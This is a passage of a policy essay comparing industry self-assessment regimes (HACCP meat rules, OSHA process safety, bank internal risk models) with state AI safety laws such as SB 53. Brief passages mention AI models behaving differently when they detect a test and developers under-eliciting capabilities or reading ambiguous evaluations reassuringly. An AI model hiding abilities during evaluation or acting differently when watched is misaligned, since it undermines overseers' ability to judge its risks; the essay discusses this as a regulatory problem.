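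The combined figure is weak evidence. FSIS warned that it had designed the tests to track individual plants, so they might not reflect contamination nationwide. The sample also changed as the rule took effect for large plants in January 1998, small ones in 1999 and the smallest in 2000. If the plants added later mostly produced beef, which has less Salmonella than chicken, the combined rate would have fallen even if no plant had improved. The drop for chickens is more convincing because it compares chickens only with other chickens.

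These stages could have allowed the kind of comparison Campbell recommended. But FSIS assigned plants by size instead of at random, so the early and late groups differed from the start.

In one of three studies that looked at illness, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS used a statistical model to estimate the rule's effect on salmonellosis, the illness that Salmonella causes. They calculated that chicken caused at least 190,000 fewer cases in 2000 than in 1995, and that the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56 percent, according to the National Chicken Council (2012), a trade group. Both worked for the agency that wrote the rule, and because it covered the whole industry, they had no unregulated chicken plants for comparison.

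Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, found no national effect of HACCP. They examined 27,790 hospitalizations of people aged 65 or over from 1991 to 2004. In their model, the rate fell by about 5 percent a year both before and after 1997, with no significant change in the trend (p = 0.92). The decline sped up in the Pacific states and stopped in part of the South.

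The two results are compatible because Salmonella also comes from other foods, and infections from those foods could have hidden an improvement in chicken. Chui and colleagues also placed the break in their trend a year before the first meat plants were required to have HACCP plans. They acknowledged that hospitalizations might have been higher without the rule.

The evidence for the juice rule is better. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) compared the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Using data from 1998 to 2008, they estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its costs.

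### What the plans cost small plants

FSIS predicted that its meat and poultry rule would cost the industry less than $50 million a year. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) put the actual cost at about $380 million a year plus $570 million in long-term investment, based on answers from 996 of the 1,725 plants surveyed. FSIS had left out most of the labor needed to comply. Even the higher annual cost was below a 1997 estimate of the health benefits, $1.9 billion a year, which assumed that the rule would prevent a fifth of the relevant illnesses.

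Overall, the cost was less than 1 percent of the price of meat, but small plants paid far more per pound. The table compares the smallest fifth of plants with the largest fifth.

| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest and largest (cents per pound) | One-time cost, smallest and largest (cents per pound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 and 0.8 | 5.5 and 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 and 0.5 | 5.0 and 0.8 |
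| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 and 0.4 | 1.3 and 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 and 0.5 | 7.9 and 1.9 |

Equipment explains part of the gap. Ollinger and colleagues calculated that a $1 million machine for heating carcasses, used for five years, would cost a very large plant about $1 per animal and one of the smallest plants more than $1,200.

The survey also suggests that the rule codified a method some companies already used, but that its details were often new to them. Large cattle slaughterhouses that had a similar system before the rule spent 0.6 cents per pound on one-time costs, compared with 1.6 cents for those that did not. But plants whose customers imposed their own safety requirements saved little, so Ollinger and colleagues inferred that FSIS had required many tasks that these customers had not.

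### The Salmonella standard and Supreme Beef

A plant can follow its plan and still sell contaminated meat if the plan is bad. FSIS therefore also set a maximum rate of Salmonella for each type of raw product, based on the national average before the rule. A plant that failed three series of Salmonella tests in a row would lose federal inspection and could not operate without it.

Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, failed all three. The limit for ground beef was 7.5 percent of samples testing positive. The Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001) records that 47 percent were positive in the first series and 20.8 percent in the second. Supreme's own tests on parallel samples from the second series found 7.5 percent positive. The company sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw its inspectors.

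Supreme argued that the Salmonella was already in the beef trimmings it bought. The USDA did not dispute this, but said it could also regulate the quality of incoming meat. The court disagreed. The law covered meat that insanitary conditions in a plant may have "rendered" harmful, and the judges took this to mean that the harmful change must happen in the plant. They also noted that Salmonella did not make raw meat illegal to sell, because normal cooking kills it.

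The court identified a flaw in the measurement, since FSIS tested only the finished product. Suppose one grinder buys beef with a contamination rate of 20 percent and sells it at the same rate. It fails the test although it added no contamination. Another grinder that buys at 1 percent and sells at 7 percent passes, even though it made its meat much worse. However, people who eat the first grinder's beef are at greater risk, and that grinder could have bought from a cleaner supplier.

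After the ruling, the USDA could no longer close a plant for exceeding the limit, according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001). When a lower court had ruled the same way, Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman (2000), in *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision*, called the standard "a clear success" that virtually all plants had met. FSIS kept testing and used failures as a reason to review a plant's plan. The combined rate of positive samples continued to fall, from 5.03 percent in 2001 to 3.8 percent in 2003, which suggests that the threat of closure was not the only thing keeping the rate down.

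### Who judged the plans

With a weaker test of results, more depended on inspectors recognizing bad plans, which most could not do. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002), an audit for Congress, found that in three districts, inspectors had failed to record basic deficiencies at about 91 percent of the plants sampled. FSIS did not expect its inspectors to judge the science behind the plans, because they lacked the training, and its specialists had reviewed only about 1 percent of plants in depth. Plants that failed two consecutive series of Salmonella tests took an average of 20 months from the first failure to pass a third series.

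Officials and inspectors blamed each other. Murano, who was in charge of food safety at the USDA in 2002, and her co-authors say that the inspectors' union contract did not allow the extra work of analyzing plans. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, the union's chairman said the agency had told inspectors that evaluating company plans "is not the government's role".

In 2002, Conagra recalled 19 million pounds of beef from a Colorado plant because of contamination. Murano and colleagues list several causes, one of which came directly from letting companies analyze their own hazards. Nine years after the Jack in the Box outbreak, many plants had decided that *E. coli* O157:H7 was not "reasonably likely to occur", so their plans did not have to control it. FSIS ordered every plant to reassess its hazards and sent teams to check the science. Illnesses from the bacteria had fallen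 by 46 percent by the end of 2004, which Murano and colleagues credit to these and other efforts. Although Murano was judging her own work, the audit supports her explanation of what went wrong.

One good reason to let companies write their own plans is cost. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) found that, except in chicken slaughter, tasks dictated by the government cost 160 to 500 percent more than letting plants meet a standard in their own way. But a law that allows this flexibility needs to set a standard for results, or at least let an official reject bad plans. It should also name the hazards that no company may leave out. SB 53 and the European Code of Practice both name such hazards, but SB 53 has neither a standard for results nor an official who approves frameworks. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers follow their frameworks,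 which is not much more than FSIS inspectors were doing when GAO criticized them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Food companies knew most of their hazards. A laboratory could identify even *E. coli* O157:H7, which was new to the public in 1993, in a sample of beef. AI developers have to plan for abilities that no model has yet shown, and for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

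A cook can measure whether meat has reached a safe temperature. AI frameworks set no comparable limit for deployment safeguards, and nobody knows how low the rate of successful jailbreaks must be to keep the risk of a biological attack acceptable.

FSIS oversaw about 5,000 plants and analyzed 49,868 Salmonella samples in 2003 alone. It could tell within months that a plant was doing badly, and researchers had enough cases of illness to look for a trend, though they still disagreed about HACCP's effect. Only about a dozen AI developers have frameworks, and the catastrophes these are meant to prevent have not happened. Regulators also cannot count on a disaster that society can survive to reveal a neglected AI hazard, as the Jack in the Box outbreak did for food.

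The filters that block weapons requests are probably the closest thing AI developers have to a critical control point. A developer can monitor them continuously, log failures and correct them. But unlike bacteria, people deliberately search for ways to get past a control, so a limit that was safe when the developer set it may not be safe a month later.

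## Process safety management in the chemical industry

Process safety management is a set of duties for companies that handle chemicals capable of causing large fires, explosions or toxic releases. A standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has made these duties compulsory in the United States since 1992. Like the food safety rules, the standard requires companies to analyze their own hazards, and much of it came from voluntary practice. OSHA has hardly changed the standard in more than thirty years, so it shows what happens to such a rule when it is rarely updated.

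### One change at one plant

Suppose a refinery wants to replace a pump that feeds 100 gallons of flammable liquid a minute into a vessel with one that feeds 150. If the new pump met the old design specifications, it would be a "replacement in kind" and workers could simply install it. Because it does not, the refinery must follow its written procedure for management of change. Before the work starts, the refinery records the reason for the change, the effects on safety, any new operating instructions, and who must approve the change.

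The standard requires a hazard analysis for every covered process, updated at least every five years. A company may also do one when it makes a change like this. The team must include people with engineering and operating expertise, someone who knows the process, and someone who knows the method of analysis. In a hazard and operability study, a common method, the team asks of each part of the process what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure were higher or lower than intended. When the team considers higher flow, it notices that the vessel's relief valve can release only 120 gallons a minute. That was enough for the old pump, but if something blocked the outlet, the new pump could burst the vessel.

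The team recommends a larger valve. Managers must resolve the recommendation and document their decision, but they may choose another solution, such as limiting the pump's speed. Before the liquid flows, a pre-startup review confirms that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are ready and the operators are trained. Engineers also update the plant's drawings. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute warns that if they don't, staff will eventually base changes on outdated information.

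OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the final rule with its official explanation, calls management of change one of the most important parts of the program because many of the accidents the agency had reviewed followed a change. One of these accidents was the 1974 explosion in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people after a temporary pipe failed.

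### From Bhopal to a federal standard

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA investigated American plants that used the same chemical and found that its rules dealt with routine exposure, not large releases. The following August, a release in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA then inspected 40 chemical plants, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures*. The agency concluded that inspectors needed to examine how companies managed safety as well as the state of their equipment.

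Industry was working on the same problem. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 to publish technical guidance. In 1988, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program, and required its members to join. That December, Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, published recommendations for managing chemicals that could cause a catastrophe. The American Petroleum Institute (API) followed in January 1990 with Recommended Practice 750 (RP 750), a 22-page document for refineries and other oil, gas and petrochemical plants.

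An explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 24 people in October 1989. OSHA proposed its standard on 17 July 1990, twelve days after another explosion in the Houston area killed 17. In November, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required OSHA to issue a final standard and listed fourteen minimum requirements for it. OSHA published the final standard in February 1992.

### What OSHA took from RP 750

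OSHA's standard also has fourteen elements, though they do not match Congress's list one for one. Eleven of them correspond to the eleven areas of RP 750. The table draws on OSHA's explanation and on *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* (Ozog and Stickles, 1991), in which two safety consultants compare RP 750 with OSHA's draft.

| Element of OSHA's standard | In RP 750? | What OSHA did |
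| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee participation | No | Added it because Congress required companies to consult workers |
| Process safety information | Yes | Used RP 750's wording for plants that have lost their original technical data |
| Process hazard analysis | Yes, with risk estimated in words or numbers | Required only a qualitative judgment of the effects on workers |
| Operating procedures | Yes | Required a yearly check that they are accurate |
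| Training | Yes, with a refresher every three years | Proposed yearly refreshers, then settled on three years |
| Contractors | No | Added duties for both the plant and the contractor |
| Pre-startup safety review | Yes | Kept it |
| Mechanical integrity | Yes | Listed the equipment itself, though many companies wanted to decide what was critical |
| Hot work permits, for jobs such as welding | Yes, among several safe work practices | Required permits for hot work; other OSHA rules covered most of the rest |
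| Management of change | Yes | Widened its own draft to include changes in procedures |
| Incident investigation | Yes | Required investigations to start within 48 hours |
| Emergency planning | Yes | Recommended drills but did not require them |
| Compliance audits | Yes, every three to five years | Required one every three years, which the company can do itself |
| Trade secrets | No | Stopped companies from withholding information needed for safety work |

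OSHA did not adopt RP 750's test for which flammable materials to cover. RP 750 applied if a "credible" failure could suddenly release more than five tons of vapor. OSHA thought that companies and inspectors would struggle to judge what was credible, so it covered any process with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid or gas, apart from a few exemptions. API objected that only a small part of a crude oil spill turns to vapor at once. OSHA's rule was easier to enforce, but it applied the same threshold to some materials that posed very different dangers.

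The overlap does not show that OSHA copied RP 750 wholesale, since Ozog and Stickles trace both documents to ORC's 1988 report. RP 750 also had very little time to serve as a trial, because OSHA published its proposal six months after API published RP 750. Marathon Oil had started to apply RP 750 but expected this to take at least five years.

Many of the individual practices predated the standard, and Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported that many processing plants already followed them. But Ozog and Stickles found that plants rarely held regular hazard reviews of existing facilities and often had no system for managing change. OSHA therefore codified the industry's view of a good program, which went well beyond what most plants did. OSHA expected compliance to cost $863.5 million a year for the first five years, before savings, which suggests that the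 standard required more than industry already did, although a union representative complained at the hearings that it would not.

Companies' experience was more useful on practical questions. BP estimated that one refinery would need more than 50,000 hours of work to start an RP 750 program, roughly a year's work for 25 people. API wanted seven years for the first hazard analyses. OSHA allowed five, partly because companies had already begun working on RP 750.

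Companies also persuaded OSHA to drop a requirement to carry out every recommendation from a hazard analysis. The Fertilizer Institute argued that an analysis team must be free to make broad recommendations "at risk of being wrong". If every recommendation became a legal duty, the team would have a reason to make fewer. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors, whose findings could have forced the company to pause. OSHA let managers reject a recommendation if they documented why, which protects honest analysis but relies on managers to act on the findings.

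### Did the standard reduce accidents?

OSHA predicted that the standard would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent after five years. The White House budget office doubted this. OSHA pointed to a 97.5 percent reduction in accidents and injuries at the chemical company Air Products, and to a consultant's clients, whose safety programs had improved by a median of nearly 75 percent after three years. The figure for a power plant project was only 56 percent. OSHA argued that it could reasonably expect 25 percentage points more than the power plant project because its standard was more comprehensive, had the force of law and dealt with greater hazards.

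The consultant's figure was weak evidence for a compulsory rule because it came from companies "committed to the development of a long-term program". A company that volunteers for such a program is likely to carry it out better than one that is required to.

Nobody has shown that the 80 percent reduction happened. The standard applied to every covered plant, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. OSHA also decided not to make plants register with it, because they already reported similar information under environmental law. Deaths are a poor measure of progress because they are concentrated in a few disasters. The Phillips explosion and another in July 1990 killed 41 people between them, so a few years with few deaths might reflect better management or just luck.

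Researchers have been able to study Responsible Care by comparing its members with chemical companies that did not belong. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the program cut accidents by more than half. Both findings can be right, since a plant can prevent explosions without reducing its everyday pollution. But companies chose whether to belong, so researchers had to estimate how members would have done outside the program.

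The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 showed that a plant could have all the required programs and still fail. It killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The dead were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, although since 1992 OSHA's standard had required hazard analyses to consider the location of facilities. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that BP had also skipped the pre-startup review that its own policy required.

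OSHA then ran a special program of refinery inspections. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) lists the five areas with the most citations as safety information, hazard analysis, operating procedures, mechanical integrity and management of change. Ozog and Stickles had named problems in all five in 1991. Citations do not measure accident rates, but these suggest that many refineries' documents did not match what happened in the plant.

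### Flexible duties and a fixed list

OSHA tried to keep the standard from going out of date. Its earlier inspections had convinced it that detailed technical rules "tend to freeze technology". When Exxon and others objected to a closed list of six hazard analysis methods, OSHA allowed any suitable method. It also let equipment tests follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", a phrase that covers newer industry standards without a change in the law.

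OSHA was less careful about which plants the standard would cover. Apart from flammable materials and explosives, coverage depends on a fixed list of toxic and reactive chemicals, with a threshold quantity for each. The draft included a formula that would have added new toxic chemicals automatically. Companies objected, partly because the formula relied on hazard values from a private association that had published only a few of them. OSHA dropped the formula and said it would develop a better one or add chemicals individually. Some commenters warned that the list would be hard to update without a published technical basis. OSHA replied that it could consider a way to add chemicals "at such time as the need arises".

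Reactive chemicals can be fairly safe alone but dangerous when heated or mixed with something else. OSHA had listed only those with the two highest danger ratings in a fire safety guide, and these ratings describe each chemical by itself. By 2002, the Chemical Safety Board had reviewed 167 serious reactive accidents since 1980, which had killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered in its process safety rules. A covered plant has to consider what happens if someone mixes the wrong materials, but the rules don't cover a plant whose only danger comes from mixing two unlisted chemicals. The board asked OSHA to close this gap, but OSHA never did.

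After the Texas City explosion, the board also asked OSHA to extend its management-of-change requirements to budget cuts, staff reductions and reorganizations that could affect safety. The engineers' own guidance, summarized by AIChE, now covers organizational changes, but OSHA's standard, which voluntary practice helped to create, still does not mention them.

In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. Ammonium nitrate was not on OSHA's list. President Obama ordered both agencies to review their rules, and OSHA began work on an update. The work stalled when Donald Trump took office but later resumed, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived*. In September 2025, OSHA moved the update to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025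 regulatory agenda* (2025). The law firm Orr & Reno reports that the update was still on that list in the 2026 agenda, which means OSHA expected to take no new step for at least a year. *Update to OSHA's PSM Regulation. Part 1* counts only a few minor revisions in the standard's first thirty years, such as a new name for safety data sheets.

OSHA could have scheduled a review at the start. The White House budget office suggested that the standard expire after five years unless accidents fell significantly. OSHA answered that companies would need all five years to comply fully, and that the chemicals would stay dangerous. A later expiry date would have met the first objection. OSHA said only that it might consider amendments if new facts emerged, and it set no date for a review.

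Much like OSHA's process safety standard, California's SB 53 combines flexible duties with fixed coverage. Developers choose their own tests and safeguards, but the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OSHA set its thresholds for the most reactive chemicals by calculating how much material would produce a blast pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch 100 meters away. Nobody can similarly calculate how much harm a given amount of training computation could cause.

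### Why the EPA's rule kept changing

In 1990, Congress also told the EPA to protect the people and environment around chemical plants. The EPA's Risk Management Program, issued in 1996, took most of its accident prevention requirements from OSHA's standard "with minor changes", as quoted in Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information*. The program applies these requirements only to its highest tier of plants and sets lighter ones for plants that pose less of a threat.

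The two rules have since had very different histories. In January 2017, the EPA responded to the West explosion by requiring outside audits after serious accidents and, in some industries, a study of safer technologies. It repealed most of these changes in 2019 under Donald Trump and brought back versions of them in 2024 under Joe Biden. In February 2026, it proposed loosening the rule again, before several of the 2024 requirements were due to start in May 2027, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux - Again*. The EPA planned to finish the new version in late 2026.

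Changes of president explain the reversals, but not why only one of the rules changed. Obama gave both agencies the same order in 2013, and only the EPA finished an update before he left office. One likely reason is that OSHA has more to prove. It must show that a safety rule will substantially reduce a significant risk, that industry can afford it and has the technology, and that no cheaper measure would be as effective. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA's rules to be "reasonable." In 2015, OSHA tried to cover more fertilizer dealers by narrowing its exemption for retailers in a memo, but a federal court struck the memo down because OSHA had not gone through formal rulemaking. The EPA's rule also protects neighbors as well as workers, which probably gives it more supporters outside the plant.

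The EPA's frequent revisions are not good evidence of learning either, because the agency reversed itself before it could have measured any results. The EPA (2026) proposes to remove burdens where no specific data show that the current rule prevents accidental releases. Several of the 2024 duties had not yet started, so they could not have produced such data. The proposal also aims to realign the rule with OSHA's standard, so OSHA's failure to update that standard has become a reason for the EPA to undo its own changes.

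## Banks' own risk models in capital rules

Banking regulators have relied on companies' own risk assessments even more than food and chemical regulators have. Since the late 1990s, they have let large banks use in-house models to calculate how much capital the rules require. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators would like, and a lower risk estimate from its own model lets a bank hold less.

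The international rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards take effect when governments adopt them. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each a fixed weight. Banks had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their weighted assets. A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent and needed $8 of capital, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. The rules first let banks use their own models for trading losses, which the 1988 accord did not cover.

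### Value at risk

Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. To calculate the one-day figure at 99 percent confidence, a bank might take the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days and apply them to its current portfolio. If the portfolio would lose more than $10 million on only five of those days, its value at risk is $10 million. The bank should expect a larger loss on about one trading day in 100, but the figure does not show how much larger.

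Banks developed value at risk so that their own managers could compare trading desks and limit their risks. In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published its method as RiskMetrics, along with market data that other firms could use. At this stage, a bank that understated its value at risk would mostly have misled its own managers.

### The 1996 rule

In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for trading risk, and banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). American regulators went further by requiring any bank with significant trading exposure to use its own value-at-risk model, under *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Federal Register, 1996).

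The Committee required banks to calculate value at risk with 99 percent confidence over a ten-day period, using at least one year of price data. A bank could get its ten-day figure by multiplying its one-day figure by the square root of ten. It had to hold capital equal to three times its average value at risk over the previous 60 business days, or the previous day's figure if that was higher. A bank with a one-day figure of $10 million would have a ten-day figure of about $32 million and, if that was also its average, would need about $95 million of capital.

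Many banks thought the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to do without one. The Committee replied that extreme price changes are more common than many models assumed, and that the past is not always a good guide to the future. Banks also had not shown that their models captured the risk of a particular bond issuer defaulting, so the Committee kept a minimum charge for such risks at half the standard amount. It offered to reconsider if the industry found a reasonable method.

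Bank regulators borrowed much more from banks' own risk models than American states have borrowed from AI safety frameworks. They took a measure that banks calculated every day, fixed its main settings in the rule, and added a safety margin where they doubted it. They could also require a bank to run its model on a test portfolio, which would let them compare different banks' results for the same portfolio.

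### Checking the models against results

The Basel Committee also took its main check, backtesting, from the banks. A bank counts the days on which its loss exceeded its one-day value at risk. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate 99 percent model should have two or three of these exceptions. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones.

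| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | None |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | A higher multiplier, unless the bank shows that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | An automatic increase, and the bank must start improving the model |

The Committee used three zones because no single cutoff works well. An accurate model has an 11 percent chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance alone, while a poor model that covers only 97 percent of days has a 13 percent chance of staying in the green zone. The yellow zone is for results that either model could produce, and the Committee put the burden of proof on the bank in those cases. Anthropic eventually did much the same with its biology tests, but the Committee had planned for inconclusive results from the start.

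These probabilities assume that each day is independent of the others. A contributor to an early *Panel Discussion* of the rule pointed out this weakness. Large losses tend to cluster in a crisis, so a model can pass for years and then fail many times in a few weeks. The Committee had warned that a model using data from an unusually calm period could produce a very low estimate of risk. Many banks went into the 2008 financial crisis with models that had this problem.

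### Credit risk and the German banks

The Basel II accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, extended the use of internal models to loans. A bank with approved models estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. With standard values for the other inputs, a company with a 0.38 percent chance of default gets a weight of about 65 percent. The bank then needs $5.19 of capital for a $100 unsecured loan to that company, instead of $8.

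Supervisors have a much harder time checking these estimates because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has 500 loans and estimates that each has a 0.2 percent annual chance of default, when the true chance is 0.4 percent. The bank would expect one default a year, but the true average would be two. Even if the bank's estimate were correct and defaults were independent, it would have two or more defaults in about one year out of four, so a single year's results would not expose the error.

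Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the 45 banks that adopted the new approach had some loans whose estimates determined their capital requirements and others whose estimates did not yet affect those requirements. The same company often had loans of both kinds from different banks. Those banks were all estimating the company's chance of default in the next year, so their estimates should have been similar.

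Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower where the estimates determined capital requirements than where they did not. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not yet determine capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
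| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The recession cannot explain the gap, since it affected both groups and the gap lasted through the recovery. Banks charged riskier borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests they knew which loans were riskier. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company. The error was largest among the loans that looked safest, where a small change in the estimate has the greatest effect on required capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted.

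Behn and colleagues calculated that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 percent more than they were required to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. They cite three studies that confirm their findings in other settings.

The paper does not accuse the banks of fraud. Risk estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. Most of the problem came from new loans. Loan officers may have left out unfavorable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management. Some of the error may also have been unintentional, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company is more likely to win its business. Supervisors had approved the models, but they had hundreds to check and could not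 see the interest rates on the loans.

The study is close to a controlled test of what happens when a company's own measure starts to have legal consequences. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even slightly cautious, where capital did not depend on them. Behn and colleagues connect the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. They doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would adjust their behavior to those models too.

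A law that required costly safeguards whenever a developer's own evaluation crossed a threshold would create a similar incentive, which Karnofsky had already felt at Anthropic. Without falsifying anything, the developer could put a little less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, or choose the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous result. Behn and colleagues exposed errors in the banks' risk estimates by comparing them with thousands of later defaults, but researchers have no such record for catastrophic AI risks.

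### Expected shortfall and the output floor

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee changed both the risk measure and how much banks could gain from using it. For trading, it replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than $10 million on ten days out of 1,000, so both have a 99 percent value at risk of $10 million. The first loses $12 million on each of those days, while the second loses $12 million on nine of them and $500 million on the tenth. The average loss over the ten days is $12 million for the first portfolio and about $61 million for the second. This example averages over the worst 1 percent of days, while the Basel rule uses the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes.

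According to Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, supervisors now approve models for each trading desk separately. This lets them reject a bad model for one desk without rejecting the rest.

Expected shortfall fixes a technical flaw, but a bank can understate it too. The output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017, addresses the incentive to do so. It prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion, and an even lower model estimate would not reduce that amount.

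By 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union was firmly committed to this compromise. In March, American regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, without the output floor, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented. He counted more than 20 ways in which the proposal was weaker than the Basel standard and feared a "race to the bottom", Banking Dive reported. The proposal also set no compliance date, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

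The EU adopted the floor but is phasing it in slowly. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the full version would raise banks' risk charges by an average of 8 percent by 2033. The floor may never apply in full. Wilkes (2026) reported in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* that the French regulator wants permanent changes, which supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist. *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) found that one option, making the temporary relief permanent, would cut requirements the most by 2033. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also plans permanent changes to the trading rules so that European banks can compete with American ones.

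### The case for keeping the models

Defenders of internal models argue that the models track risk better than crude fixed weights. The 1988 accord's fixed weight for company loans encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, because those loans paid more interest but required no extra capital. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that dropping credit models would give American banks higher capital charges than their foreign peers.

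The German study partly supports the defenders. The models that determined capital produced risk estimates that were too low overall, but they were better than the other models at predicting which borrowers would default. Behn and colleagues also left open whether the reform's benefits, such as more lending, outweighed its drawbacks.

*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports a senior French regulator's view that supervisors have since reviewed and repaired the models, and that this has already dealt with the unexplained differences between banks' risk weights. The European Central Bank's review, which began in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations. The German data end in 2012, so they cannot show whether the repairs worked. Agreement between banks is not enough to show it either, because all of their models could be too optimistic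 by the same amount.

The output floor is a reasonable answer to this uncertainty, since it lets supervisors use banks' models without trusting them completely. However, a bank with truly safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs. When the floor determines a bank's total, the bank also regains some of the old incentive to choose riskier loans within the same fixed category. An AI law could similarly require every large developer to apply some basic safeguards, such as filters for weapons requests, whatever its own evaluations show. Developers of harmless models would have to add safeguards they didn't need, but no developer could avoid the requirement by finding that its own model was safe.

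## Whether early templates lock in weak designs

OSHA never closed the gap in its chemical list that investigators pointed out in 2002, but banking regulators changed their main measure of trading risk after the 2008 crisis. Weaknesses in the American AI laws could likewise persist or be corrected. Three states have enacted much the same text and Congress has borrowed parts of it, so a mistake in that text could be hard to remove.

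### When persistence counts as lock-in

A process is path dependent if small early events can decide where it ends up. The economist Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers chose the layout partly to keep the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists then learned it, employers bought machines their typists could use, and manufacturers built what employers bought. David argued that QWERTY survived long after jamming had stopped being a problem, even though August Dvorak had patented a faster layout in the 1930s.

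Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value A at 8 and B at 10, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. There is a one in eight chance that the first three buyers all prefer A. If they do, a fourth buyer who prefers B will still choose A, because A is now worth 11 to them and B only 10. Every later buyer will also choose A. Arthur called this lock-in, and showed that a market can get stuck with one technology even when the other would have been better in the long run.

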